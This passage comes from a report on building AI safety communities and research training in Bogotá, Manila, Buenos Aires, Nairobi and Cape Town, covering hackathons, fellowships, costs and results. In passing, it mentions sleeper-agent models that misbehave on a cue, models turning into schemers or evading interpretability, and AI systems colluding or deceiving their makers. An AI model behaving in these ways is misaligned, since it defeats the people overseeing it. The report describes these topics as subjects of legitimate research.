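Gelves did most of the preparation with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild AI Safety Colombia's website in Spanish and English, with profiles of the judges and speakers. He used Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, to find the WhatsApp groups of Colombia's technology and AI communities and draft a message for each. He researched possible judges and speakers with Apify, a tool for collecting data from websites, and sent automated but personalised emails to about 50 professors. The tools cost about $330.

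*Global South AI Safety Hackathon Bogotá application deadline* (2026) contains one of the invitations, which Gelves posted in a technology group's chat on 3 June, nine days before applications closed. It listed Juan Felipe Cerón of OpenAI and Congressman Alejandro Toro, a co-author of Colombia's bill on autonomous weapons, for the opening. Toro later cancelled, and Cerón spoke by video at the end rather than at the opening.

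The messages and LinkedIn posts brought more than 3,000 people to the website. Gelves also spent about $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which produced one application. He advises others to skip paid advertising, though the Budapest group usually relied on it to fill its courses.

It is hard to say how many of the 179 applications resulted from the agents' work. Gelves thinks the judges and speakers, from organisations such as OpenAI, Google and the United Nations, did the most to attract strong applicants. One person with a job reached more applicants in six weeks than six Mexican volunteers did in three months, though Bogotá is a much bigger city than Mérida. But he could hardly have written to all those groups and professors without the agents.

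The agents saved Gelves time on writing and searching, but he still had to check what they and other people produced. The volunteer's disappointing opening included a governance talk written by AI, which Gelves would presumably have rejected if he had read it. Automated email to professors also makes Araujo's worry about bad first impressions more serious, because an organiser can now make a bad impression on fifty professors in an afternoon. Gelves doesn't report any complaints, but an irritated professor would probably just have deleted the email.

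### The weeks after the event

The Chilean organisers ended the second day without a proper closing session, and some teams felt lost when they continued from home. Many participants were eager to take a course, but the group opened applications late. The organisers also thought they should have followed up faster and talked more about the group while everyone was in the room. Alignment Ecosystem Development still listed the group as active three years later, though it isn't clear whether anyone from that first weekend was still involved.

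Gelves had done more by the time he wrote his account, a month after the event. There had been a picnic, individual conversations and a small writing contest. He was posting entry-level opportunities every day in a WhatsApp group and pointing people to courses and conferences abroad. One of the speakers was discussing a research group on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. In the survey, nine of 16 people said they were continuing their project or starting related work, but he hadn't yet reported how many kept going.

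Apart chose one project from Mexico for its research fellowship, although the Mexican sites had placed only one project in the top 20%. The chosen project is a framework for measuring how vulnerable a middle-sized power is to AI and protecting its sovereignty. The organisers say that several research centres and the government of Jalisco, the state around Guadalajara, have since taken an interest.

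Most follow-up is less visible than this. In its first year, Budapest AI Safety held a retreat for about 20 people, arranged social evenings for five to 15 people, started a monthly newsletter and helped members attend a conference in Warsaw. The organiser came to think that the social evenings weren't worth much staff time and that volunteers should run them. One person who discovered AI safety at the second hackathon later took a job with the group, and other members got into MATS and AI Safety Camp, a research programme.

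The Budapest organiser also warns against expecting people who loved a hackathon to sign up for the next course unprompted, and recommends writing to them within a day or two. This is hard after a weekend with little sleep, especially for an organiser who goes back to work on Monday.

Without this slower work, the projects tend not to progress after the weekend. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* makes this point even about Buenos Aires, which has the region's strongest community. Researchers there have produced good papers on hackathon schedules with volunteer labour, but without a permanent institution the papers don't develop into a research programme.

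### Whether the organiser's time is the limit

Gelves concludes that his group was limited by his own time rather than by talent or money. He had 179 applicants and spent $104 per participant, but he did all the outreach and follow-up on nights and weekends. He would like funding to do the work full time, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but other groups have had the same trouble. The Chilean organisers were late with almost everything after their event. The Budapest organiser tried to grow quickly and admits setting goals that strained the team and probably reduced what it could achieve in the long run.

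Bogotá had plenty of beginners, but Gelves also writes that Colombia's best technical AI safety people are few and mostly live abroad, which is why his technical teams had too little help. More free time for Gelves would not have fixed this shortage of experts.

Money can give organisers more time, because a salary would let a volunteer do the work during the day instead of in the evenings. The Budapest group could pay people part-time to lead its technical and policy courses, which freed the organiser to plan and handle operations. But a grant helps only if there is someone suitable to pay. The Hanoi AI Safety Network had money but no successor when its organiser left. Gelves has not yet found the experienced co-director he wants. In Vancouver, the group provided dinner for weeks during the first term's course, but only one participant wanted to help teach the second.

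People are more likely to become organisers if they see a competent group at work and get something to do. At the Vancouver group's launch event, which drew more than 50 people, three offered to help, and two of them were in the core team by the end of the year. An organiser in Lusaka could use the first event partly to look for someone like this, and make time on Sunday evening to ask for help.

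A volunteer with eight hours a week can probably lead one course group properly or prepare one hackathon, but not both at once. The Chilean experience suggests at least setting the course date before the hackathon begins, so that the organiser can take names for the course at the event and only has to send a reminder the following Monday.

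## Training programmes in Manila, Buenos Aires and Nairobi

A course and a hackathon can take a beginner to a first small project. Learning to do research takes months longer and needs regular guidance. WhiteBox Research in Manila tried to provide this longer training through Saturday classes and mentors abroad. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) runs courses and workshops that lead towards a research fellowship at the city's public university. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program teaches recent African graduates about AI risk and then supervises their research, much of it on law and policy.

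It is easier to find out what these programmes teach than whether their students became researchers. WhiteBox comes closest to being testable because its team published numerical forecasts of its own results.

### Why WhiteBox chose interpretability

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and does arithmetic on them to predict the next word. Engineers decide how the model learns, but not which calculations it ends up doing. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what those calculations are. They look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something recognisable, such as an open bracket. They also look for circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out one step of a task. To test an explanation, they alter part of the circuit and check whether the model's answer changes as they predicted.

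*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work grew. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By mid-2024, when WhiteBox's first students were starting their own projects, other researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Safety researchers hope that examining a model's internal calculations will reveal problems that ordinary tests miss, such as a model behaving well only while people are testing it.

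The founders chose interpretability partly because beginners get quick feedback. A student can change one part of a small model and see within minutes whether the output changes. A student of AI policy may wait years to learn whether an idea was good. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had also published a list of 200 open problems, so participants in Manila didn't have to come up with their own research questions. In its 2023 proposal, WhiteBox Research argued that a group could build more expertise by specialising than by covering many topics, as ML4Good and other introductory programmes do.

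Tan, the co-founder who ran operations, wanted Nanda's problems to make newcomers learn the basics quickly. He didn't expect immediately useful research from them, and he later told donors that WhiteBox wasn't assuming the problems were vital to safety.

That is a better reason for the choice than interpretability's direct value for safety, which is still in doubt. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that a partial explanation can give people false confidence. But someone who has learned to run careful experiments on a language model can use that skill elsewhere in AI safety, as several of WhiteBox's students soon did.

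### Choosing 13 people from 53

WhiteBox spent about a month on publicity. The most productive part may have been an online discussion of career planning. Around 27 people attended, and four of them were among the 13 WhiteBox later accepted.

WhiteBox Research selected people in three stages:

- Applicants first solved Bongard problems, in which they look at two sets of simple drawings and find the rule that separates them. They also wrote short essays on two alignment readings, one about how a model in training might turn into a flatterer or a schemer, and one about how a model might evade interpretability.
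- Those who passed wrote code for problems that were hard to solve even with the help of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- The last stage was an unstructured interview, in the style of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast.

These stages tested reasoning and interest more than knowledge. Participants were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. One had raised money for a start-up at 19, and another had won a gold medal in Taiwan for chemistry research she did in high school. WhiteBox preferred such people to more experienced applicants, but had to spend longer on basic machine learning, which left less time for interpretability before the research began.

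The founders also wanted a training process that others could reproduce. Another organiser could easily reuse the puzzles and the coding test, though the test would need harder problems because AI systems now write code far better than GPT-4 did. The interview would be harder to copy because it depends so much on the interviewer. WhiteBox could have checked whether scores at each stage predicted good research, though 13 people are too few for a firm answer.

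### Five months of Saturdays

The fellowship took 10 to 15 hours a week, most of them in an eight-hour Saturday session. The training phase ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024. Participants read the material at home and spent the sessions on exercises, which they submitted through an online system that returned feedback.

Training ended with a two-day hackathon. The winning group studied GPT-2, a small and freely available model. They first repeated a published experiment that had found a single neuron that makes the model more likely to produce the word "an". They then used the same methods to look for the parts of the model that determine whether it produces "has" or "have", and called their report "We has an neuron". It was a good exercise for beginners because they could compare the first half with a known answer before trying something new.

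Ten of the 13 participants went on to the research phase, which ran from 1 June to 31 August. WhiteBox Research admitted only people who had succeeded in training, so the other three may have dropped out or fallen short. On average, participants went from feeling "neutral" about becoming an AI safety or interpretability researcher to ranking it among their top three career plans. By then they had given up 11 Saturdays and knew the staff well, so they may have felt some pressure to sound keen.

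Donors had worried in 2023 that mentors were the weak point. By the summer WhiteBox had found three outside mentors: Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng. Six fellows each worked alone on a problem from Nanda's list. Two others were interns on an Apart Research project that tested whether AI systems could help with catastrophic cyberattacks, and two studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when given a particular cue. Three mentors were few for ten people, though the interns presumably also had supervisors at Apart.

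In May 2024 four of the fellows took third place and $300 in an Apart hackathon with a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. Kyle Reynoso, a WhiteBox staff member, advised them. Earlier that month Reynoso had won first place in another Apart hackathon with a fifth fellow, Ivan Enclonar, and Lexley Villasis, for a project on removing hazardous knowledge from open models. Apart then invited all five fellows to join its longer research programme, Apart Lab.

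WhiteBox reached one of the milestones in the original proposal, third place in a hackathon, within about three months of starting to teach. Reynoso took part in both teams, so it is harder to tell how much the fellows could have done alone. The third-place project also tested behaviour, which suggests that the students benefited more from general research training than from the founders' chosen specialism.

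### The forecasts and the results

In mid-2024 the three members of the team each estimated their chances of reaching several goals, and WhiteBox Research published the averages.

| Goal | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve, or make substantial progress on, four open problems | September 2024 | 54% |
| One fellow gets a research fellowship, job or grant, at least half-time, that they would not have got otherwise | December 2024 | 75% |
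| Four fellows spend 10 hours a week on further study or projects | December 2024 | 79% |
| Fellows solve or advance eight more problems | May 2025 | 55% |
| Two more fellows get such a fellowship, job or grant | May 2025 | 65% |
| Four more fellows spend 10 hours a week on further study or projects | May 2025 | 89% |

The team's forecasts for 2025 assume that it had already met the matching goals for 2024. Multiplying each 2025 forecast by the matching 2024 one gives the team's estimated chance of reaching both goals, which is about 30% for the research goal of twelve open problems, 49% for the career goal of three people in outside positions, and 70% for the goal of eight people who keep studying.

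The 54% was still fairly bold. Only six fellows were working on Nanda's problems, and four had to succeed. If their chances were equal and independent, each would have needed about a 60% chance of success. Most were about 21 and had eleven weeks of part-time training. But the team set a modest standard, since a post as rigorous as the one about the "an" neuron would count as substantial progress.

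The career goal was relaxed between spring and summer, from a full-time fellowship such as MATS to a half-time place, with Apart Lab counting. The team first gave the easier goal a 52% chance, then raised it to 75% in July after Apart's five invitations. The increase was reasonable, but the forecast is much weaker than a 75% chance of a place at MATS would have been, because a half-time place at Apart Lab was enough to meet the goal.

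The forecasts also assumed full funding for a second cohort. WhiteBox asked for $136,240 and got about $95,000, enough for a smaller version of its plan. On a strict reading, the forecasts may no longer apply.

Tan wrote his final reports to donors while the second cohort was under way. In them he accounted for the money and referred readers to a separate retrospective on the first cohort, but he didn't say which forecasts had come true. It was unusually honest of a small group to publish forecasts, and it is a pity that donors can't score them from these reports alone. WhiteBox had wanted at least 12 people to finish the second cohort's training and at least 10 to finish its research phase. Final results for that cohort don't appear to be public.

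The clearest career success is Reynoso, a member of staff. According to AI Safety Diliman, he joined as a part-time teaching assistant, became learning director, and later held a research fellowship at Pivotal in London. He had graduated in computer science with the highest honours and was already working as a machine-learning engineer when WhiteBox hired him, but teaching interpretability for a year or so may have prepared him for research better than taking the course would have.

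WhiteBox has probably stopped running fellowships. Tan now works at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and describes WhiteBox in the past tense. An undated donation page still describes WhiteBox as a non-profit that aims to develop researchers in Asia, and it seems not to have announced that it has closed.

Training in Manila has continued under AI Safety Diliman, which Villasis leads, but the subject is now governance. The group's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day* lists projects on AI in schools and the courts, a dialogue with outsourcing workers, and a test of whether language models' answers favour one side in the impeachment of the Philippine vice-president, Sara Duterte. Manila Bulletin reported that the organisers want rules that fit Philippine conditions. These students are less likely to need a mentor in Berkeley, and they can interview call-centre workers in their own city.

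### The cost of a WhiteBox fellow

WhiteBox Research raised $72,490 for its first cohort. That is about $5,600 for each of the 13 people it accepted, or $7,200 for each of the ten who began research. If only seven completed the research phase, the team's minimum target, the figure is about $10,400 each.

These figures may be too low, because Tan later mentioned a second grant that also helped to pay for the cohort. They include only money raised, so they leave out the fellows' own time and any free help from advisers and mentors. Each fellow gave between 240 and 360 hours over 24 weeks for an honorarium of about $178.

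In other respects the figures make the programme look expensive. The founders were writing a curriculum for the first time and had planned to spend a fifth of their hours on their own training. A second cohort should have been cheaper per person, but if it met its targets, it cost about $7,900 for each person who finished training and $9,500 for each who finished research. The main reason was a larger staff. Donors funded a plan with 2.75 full-time jobs over eight months, compared with 1.9 over nine months in the original proposal.

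The cost per fellow is also very different from the cost per researcher. WhiteBox spent $72,490 on ten fellows. If two of them became researchers because of the programme, it spent about $36,000 on each. If none did, the students still learned a difficult subject, which may have been useful to them.

### From a Friday course to a fellowship in Buenos Aires

BAISH started in 2024 and breaks the path to research into smaller steps. Students begin with a 13-week introductory course on Friday afternoons. They spend two and a half hours in class and about as long reading, and finish with a small project. To get a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine sessions and complete the project. The course requires good English, which rules out some capable students in a Spanish-speaking city but prepares the rest for a field that publishes almost entirely in English.

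BAISH's *Our Programs* describes the next steps. In a Tuesday workshop, students write code to repeat recent AI safety experiments. Every other Thursday, members present papers to each other and record the talks for YouTube. After that they can join research sprints, including Apart's hackathons.

Repeating published experiments is a clever way to train students when mentors are scarce. Students whose results match the paper's have probably understood the method, and the others have a specific discrepancy to investigate. But students still need an experienced person to teach them how to choose a good research question.

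BAISH finds such people at the University of Buenos Aires, through AISAR, a scholarship programme in AI safety research. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martínez Suñé organised it at the university's Institute of Computer Science. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025), the programme pairs students with established researchers there, partly to encourage the university to take up AI safety. Scholars work in person for 20 hours a week over six months, on subjects such as interpretability, testing and the supervision of AI systems.

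Local professors know how to supervise a thesis, and they can notice that a student is stuck sooner than a mentor who meets the student by video call. But some may know little about AI safety and could approve a project that researchers elsewhere have already tried and abandoned. The organisers can partly make up for this with their own research experience. Arcuschin has published on whether people can monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, and Martínez Suñé has worked on combining language models with automated planning to get measurable safety guarantees.

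Martínez Suñé's experience shows how training abroad can help at home. He took part in the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, which had a base in London. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* reports that, as a direct result, he received a postdoctoral offer from a leading university and began setting up an AI safety scholarship. Within about a year, his fellowship had helped to create six places in Buenos Aires.

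AISAR's first round, in the second half of 2025, had six scholars, and BAISH says the next will have 15. Unless the number of supervisors also more than doubles, each scholar will get less attention, and a university with few AI safety researchers may struggle to find enough supervisors.

### Placements and papers in Buenos Aires

By mid-2026 BAISH said it had been instrumental in placing at least five members in full-time AI safety jobs, at organisations including Apart Research, 80,000 Hours and Equistamp. The five include directors of BAISH. Its website names two co-founders, so if both are among the five, three of the jobs went to other people.

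Five would be a respectable number for a two-year-old group run by volunteers, but it is hard to turn into a success rate. More than 80 people have taken part in BAISH's courses, so five would be about 6%, but the directors taught the courses and some of the others may never have taken one. Five would be about 2% of the more than 250 people in BAISH's WhatsApp group.

BAISH has also helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes. The places it lists add up to 25, presumably because some people attended more than one:

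| Programme | Places |
|---|---|
| ML4Good | 8 |
| MARS | 4 |
| SPAR | 4 |
| ARENA | 2 |
| Cambria | 2 |
| Five other programmes | 1 each |

At least ten of these places were for further training, at ML4Good and ARENA. Eight were at MARS and SPAR, where newcomers do research with a mentor. None of the listed places was at MATS. BAISH seems good at getting people to the next stage, since outside selectors have repeatedly accepted them. It is less clear how many will go further.

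The research on BAISH's website is solid for such a young group. In his master's thesis, Joaquín Machulsky used a standard collection of handwritten digits to study whether a weak judge can reach the right answer by listening to two stronger AI systems argue. This was a sensible choice for a student because experiments on small images need little computing power. Another paper found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for positions they already favour. If this holds for stronger systems, a human judge should find it easier to pick the honest side.

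However, most of the work on the list is by the founders rather than their students. Three of its seven items are papers co-written by co-founder Eitan Sprejer, and three are hackathon projects by the other co-founder, Luca De Leo, with various teams. One of De Leo's projects won first place by finding four ways around a proposed ban on superintelligent AI. Only Machulsky's thesis has a BAISH author who is not a co-founder, although some of the other co-authors may have come through BAISH events.

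All seven papers date from June to November 2025, when AISAR's first scholars were still at work or had not yet begun. The scholars' own papers will be a much better test of whether the programme can train researchers, since the founders could evidently do research already.

### Law and governance in Nairobi

Law graduates can contribute to AI safety without learning to analyse the inner workings of neural networks. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, his research covers liability for highly capable AI, algorithmic discrimination, and what countries in the global south can do about catastrophic risks. Many ILINA fellows work on similar questions.

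ILINA's Junior Research Fellowship is a weekly seminar followed by a supervised project. In 2026 the seminar ran from April to June and the projects from August to November, at 20 or more hours a week, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing labelled as AI-generated. The programme is remote, with occasional meetings in person. The governance track requires a background in social science or the humanities, and the technical track requires programming and quantitative skills. All applicants must have a degree or be about to finish one.

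Starting with seminars suits people from other subjects. A new law graduate can read a statute but may not know what the most capable AI systems can do, and could easily spend four months on a question that an engineer would quickly dismiss. Three months of seminars should prevent the worst of these mistakes. The month between the two phases also gives fellows time to settle on a question.

ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas for 2026, including whistleblower protection. The law in many places protects employees who have a "reasonable belief" that something is wrong, but it developed around fraud and unsafe workplaces, where the facts are easier to settle. If an engineer reports that a new model could help someone make a weapon, and experts disagree about whether the danger exists, a court may not know whether the engineer's belief counts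 as reasonable. A fellow could compare how different countries apply the test and propose a better one. ILINA asks applicants to name the unresolved question, explain why earlier research hasn't answered it, and show who would gain or lose protection.

Fellows can study what a country with a smaller regulator should change when it borrows rules from the European Union's AI Act. Somebody should do this before the law passes, because the Latin American bills that copied the Act added nothing on loss of control. ILINA also wants fellows to use published research and interviews with experts to study threats that would not exist in the global south without the most advanced AI.

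ILINA Program's research agenda has broadened since 2025. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* focused on catastrophic risks, including how to prevent biological attacks and how to persuade governments in the global south to worry more about existential risk. The 2026 list keeps biological and chemical hazards but adds surveillance, censorship and misuse in healthcare. Most of these projects need a library, a few interviews and a supervisor who reads drafts carefully. An African law graduate may also know things about local courts and ministries that a researcher in London would have to look up. A Twi speaker at Masakhane had a similar advantage.

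The ILINA Program has said much less about its results. In a funding application, it says it has helped talented Africans join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organisations. The application gives no names or numbers, and ILINA doesn't appear to have published a list of alumni elsewhere. One supporter wrote that he was betting on the founder, whose work he knew. That is a reasonable basis for a small grant, but an organiser in Accra would learn little from it about whether to copy the programme.

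### How the designs compare

The programmes give fellows very different amounts of research time. The hours below are the length of each research phase multiplied by its weekly commitment.

| | WhiteBox, first cohort | AISAR | ILINA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research phase | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Research hours per person | 130–195 | About 520 | At least 350 |
| Mentors | Three from abroad, mostly by video | University researchers in Buenos Aires | Personal mentors, mostly remote |
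| Whom it selects | Beginners with high scores on puzzles and coding | Advanced students | Recent graduates in two tracks |
| Retention | 10 of 13 began research | Not published | Not published |

WhiteBox's fellows had the equivalent of about a month of full-time research, or slightly more. That is enough to learn whether they liked it, and perhaps to write one good post. AISAR's scholars have more than three months' worth, and many of them have probably taken a BAISH course first. Of the two, AISAR's design looks more promising for producing researchers locally, although its first test is very small, with only six scholars.

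AISAR may not cost much more per hour than WhiteBox. If it spent its whole first grant of $77,000 on six scholars, that was about $12,800 per scholar, or $25 per hour worked. WhiteBox spent $20 to $30 per hour, counting both training and research. Much of the difference in cost per person therefore comes from the length of the programmes.

The choice of mentors affects what remains after a programme ends. A professor who supervises an AISAR scholar this year can supervise another next year, even if the organisers leave. WhiteBox's mentors had no such tie to Manila, and the programme apparently ended when its small team moved on. ILINA depends heavily on Abungu, but remote supervision lets it draw on people in several countries. It also lets a graduate in Kigali take part without a visa. But fellows scattered across Africa don't meet every Saturday, so ILINA probably does less than the others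 to create a community in any one city.

The programmes' results are hard to compare because their participants start with different levels of experience. WhiteBox looked for gifted beginners and AISAR takes advanced students, so a paper from AISAR would be weaker evidence than one from WhiteBox that the programme taught its author to do research. ILINA's fellows already have degrees, and some may have written a good dissertation before they applied. A fair comparison would need a sample of each participant's work from before the programme.

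### What the programmes haven't measured

The most important gap in the evidence is the programmes' counterfactual effect. Under its targets, WhiteBox would count an accepted fellow only if they would not have got the place otherwise, but the team didn't explain in its application how it would decide this. BAISH calls its part in the placements "instrumental", which could mean anything from teaching someone the subject to forwarding an advertisement. ILINA may well have the largest effect per person, because African law graduates have few other ways into this field, but this is a guess until it follows up its applicants.

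None of the three programmes appears to have published a before-and-after test of participants' skills, or asked outside researchers to grade projects without knowing who wrote them. Hackathon prizes and fellowship places provide some outside evidence of skill, but they go mostly to the best few participants. They provide no evidence about a mid-ranking fellow who finished a project and went back to an ordinary job.

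Following up with participants would take little effort. MATS contacted the 36 scholars in the extension of its spring 2024 programme about five months after it ended. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Those scholars had come through a competitive programme, so organisers in Manila should not expect the same figure, but the method would work just as well there. WhiteBox's first cohort finished in August 2024, and someone could email all 13 members in an afternoon to find out what they are doing now.

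## Working with frontier laboratories and researchers from a distance

People in London or Berkeley get advice, computing power, paid work and news of jobs largely from others in the same building. A group in Cape Town or Manila has to arrange each of these separately with somebody abroad. WhiteBox looked for mentors this way and was slow to find them. Other groups have since built more formal links, through a foundation, a government institute or a remote fellowship. How well such a link works depends a good deal on what the person abroad gets from it.

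### Three months in Cape Town

The most ambitious attempt in Africa so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, and how to stop them colluding. Fellows could also study gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state.

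Four organisations shared the work. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded it, oversaw the research and asked people in its network to be mentors. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative offered a university setting and possible research posts afterwards. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, helped with operations. The South Africans also adapted the method of its fellowship, which had earlier helped Agustín Martínez Suñé start a scholarship in Buenos Aires. This division seems sensible, because a small group in Cape Town would have struggled to recruit a Google DeepMind researcher by itself, and housing ten people there would have been hard for a foundation abroad.

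In their 2025 funding application on Manifund, the organisers estimated the full cost of a fellow at about $20,500. Stipends made up 46% of that, housing 10%, research managers' pay 9% and travel 5%. When they applied, the organisers had $30,000 and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the foundation, together enough for six fellows. They thought six were too few to form a useful network and wanted 12 to 15. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, but the final number was ten, which would cost about $205,000 at the estimated rate.

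If the fellows worked 40 hours a week for 13 weeks, the budget comes to about $39 an hour. AISAR's scholars in Buenos Aires work the same 520 hours over six months for about $25 an hour. Part of the difference pays for flights, housing and meals, which students who already live in the city don't need.

More than 1,000 people applied to the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which runs for three months in Cape Town. The organisers say the applicants included Africans who had published papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The fellowship offered flights from anywhere in the world and $3,000 a month, and it paid $200 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. So we know that a lot of people, many of them able, wanted to take part, but not how many of them were African.

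#### How many fellows were African

The organisers don't appear to have published the number of African fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists eight countries for the ten fellows: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. If each fellow counts under one country, at least six came from the six countries outside Africa, so between two and four were African. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an AI-generated listing of the programme, says that at least 30% of fellows would be South African. If the organisers kept to that, three fellows were South African and one was Sudanese.

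Four African fellows out of ten is fairly low for a programme that aimed to give African talent a way into AI safety. At the planned cost, that is about $51,000 per African fellow. This measure is harsh, because the organisers also wanted to offer a place to researchers who can't easily get into Britain or the United States, and to make Cape Town a research hub, which needs people from elsewhere. The fellowship didn't sponsor visas, but foreigners could come as visitors and get help with extensions. A fellow from Sudan or India may have benefited a good deal from that, but the American and the Swiss could probably have found somewhere to work closer to home.

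#### Mentors abroad and a research manager in the room

The foundation names eight of the mentors. Joel Leibo works at Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory. Six were at universities or research institutes in the United States, Canada, Germany and Singapore, and Lewis Hammond directs research at the foundation. None of the eight institutions is in Africa, so the mentors presumably did most of the supervision by video.

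The programme made up for this with research managers, who gave guidance, career coaching and help with projects throughout. One was Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town who had published at two of the leading machine-learning conferences. A research manager can notice when a fellow is stuck and help turn the problem into a question the mentor can answer later that week. The Budapest and Bogotá hackathons both had trouble because they had no one in this role. Research managers are also cheap, at about $1,850 per fellow.

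The fellowship opened with a retreat and ended with a showcase at the university for more than 80 guests. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low presented Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in a debate with other agents. Omer Abead built a test of whether agents share private information only when they should. For example, an assistant that books a doctor's appointment should tell the clinic's agent about an allergy but has no reason to tell the taxi firm's agent. Akash Kundu studied agents that cooperate because they recognise how similar they are. In a game where each side gains by cheating, an agent that meets a near-copy of itself has a reason not to cheat, because it can expect the copy to do whatever it does.

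None of these subjects seems to require a laboratory's private models, so cooperative AI is a good choice for a site far from the laboratories. The fellows' main public outputs so far are research posters. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, calls the programme a great success, but outsiders can judge it better once reviewers have accepted or rejected the papers.

#### Whether the links lasted

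In its summary two months after the fellowship ended, the Cooperative AI Foundation mentioned no continuing projects between fellows and mentors, and no fellow who had taken a post at the university. It was early, and some mentors may well still be working with their fellows. Anyone following up in 2027 could ask each fellow whether they had spoken to their mentor in the past three months, and about what.

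A link that already existed looks more durable. According to *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the Cooperative AI Foundation was supporting Formanek's doctorate before the fellowship began. One of his supervisors, Jonathan Shock, directs the university's AI initiative and helps lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. These people had reasons to talk every month even without a fellowship, which may be partly why the fellowship happened. An organiser in Accra who wants something similar might do better to start with one funded doctoral student than with a cohort.

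The organisers also tried to create links inside South Africa. On 27 March 2026, AI Safety South Africa and the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop where researchers presented work on AI safety, cooperative AI and governance. Stellenbosch is less than an hour's drive from Cape Town, so a fellow who stays in the country doesn't need a grant to keep up a contact made there.

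### Mentors who need help with their own projects

Remote programmes avoid most of the cost of a programme in Cape Town. In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, mentors offer projects and applicants say which ones they want to join. The projects are part-time and last three months. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, and SPAR calls it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. According to SPAR's call for mentors, past mentors have come from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Harvard.

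SPAR mentees get guidance and experience, and their mentors get help with research they already wanted to do. That is probably why SPAR could fill a list of 130 projects while WhiteBox, where mentors would have helped students with the students' own research problems, was struggling to find mentors. The drawback, as with most mentors abroad, is that the mentor chooses the subject.

Mentors' time is also limited. SPAR lets them commit anywhere from two to ten hours a week, so a mentor with two hours and four mentees can give each half an hour, which is less than WhiteBox was asking for. Mentors needn't be senior either. SPAR typically looks for the experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS scholar, which is probably enough for a first project. The programme ends with a demonstration day attended by AI safety organisations, which gives somebody in Lusaka a small substitute for meeting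 an employer informally in person.

Time zones matter more than the programmes' advertisements suggest. Cape Town is one or two hours ahead of London, so a fellow there can ask a British mentor a question at lunchtime and get an answer that afternoon. Manila is 15 or 16 hours ahead of Berkeley. A student with an office job in Manila can only talk to a Californian mentor early in the morning or late at night, and a misunderstanding can easily take two days to clear up.

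Apart Research selects people for remote mentoring based on work they have already done. The best teams from its weekend hackathons enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. The best of these teams then move on to a fellowship of four to six months. By November 2025, Apart counted 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications. That is about one paper for every five fellows, though fellows who worked in teams would have shared a paper.

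Apart says it spends roughly $1,000 on each person in the Studio and $5,000 on each fellow. Partners provide free computing worth at least as much again. A fellow there costs about a quarter of what one in Cape Town does. But the $5,000 goes to Apart's own staff, so fellows presumably have to support themselves, and anyone who needs a full-time salary will have to do the research outside working hours. Staffing also limits how many people a remote programme can support. In late 2025 Apart, with about four full-time staff, said it could not support all its qualified applicants.

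Some former participants have joined a laboratory this way. Prithvi Shahani used work done at Apart to get a job at Anthropic. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow there, estimates that Apart's programme saved him one and a half to two years. Apart chose these examples to persuade donors, and they don't include anyone who did the fellowship from a city like Lagos and never heard back from a laboratory. Still, they suggest that a laboratory will take finished work from a remote programme seriously.

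### Bounties and contract work

A group can also sell its work. The British government's AI Security Institute has paid bounties, which are fixed rewards for completing a specified piece of research. Hyams led a four-person team in Cape Town that completed four of these bounties.

Contact is easier here than in mentoring, because the institute publishes requests for the tests it wants and strangers can respond. The institute gets tests without hiring anyone, and the group gets money, practice and a customer who can vouch for it. AI Safety South Africa won a research grant from the same institute in 2025, and it probably helped that the institute knew the group's work. METR, which has commissioned test tasks through Apart's hackathons, hired one participant, Sami Jawhar, largely because of what he built at one of them.

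A weakness of bounties is that they pay only for work that succeeds. A team in London with other contracts can get through a month without a payment, but four people in Nairobi with rent to pay may not be able to. The hours, payments and number of failed attempts behind the four bounties don't appear to be public, so another group can't tell whether this was decent pay or a cheap way to build a reputation. A client can also stop commissioning work whenever its budget changes.

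Outsiders are also limited in how much they can learn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their makers, points out that a dangerous model might already be in use inside the company by then, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. It cites the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident began during development, long before any final test could have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees.

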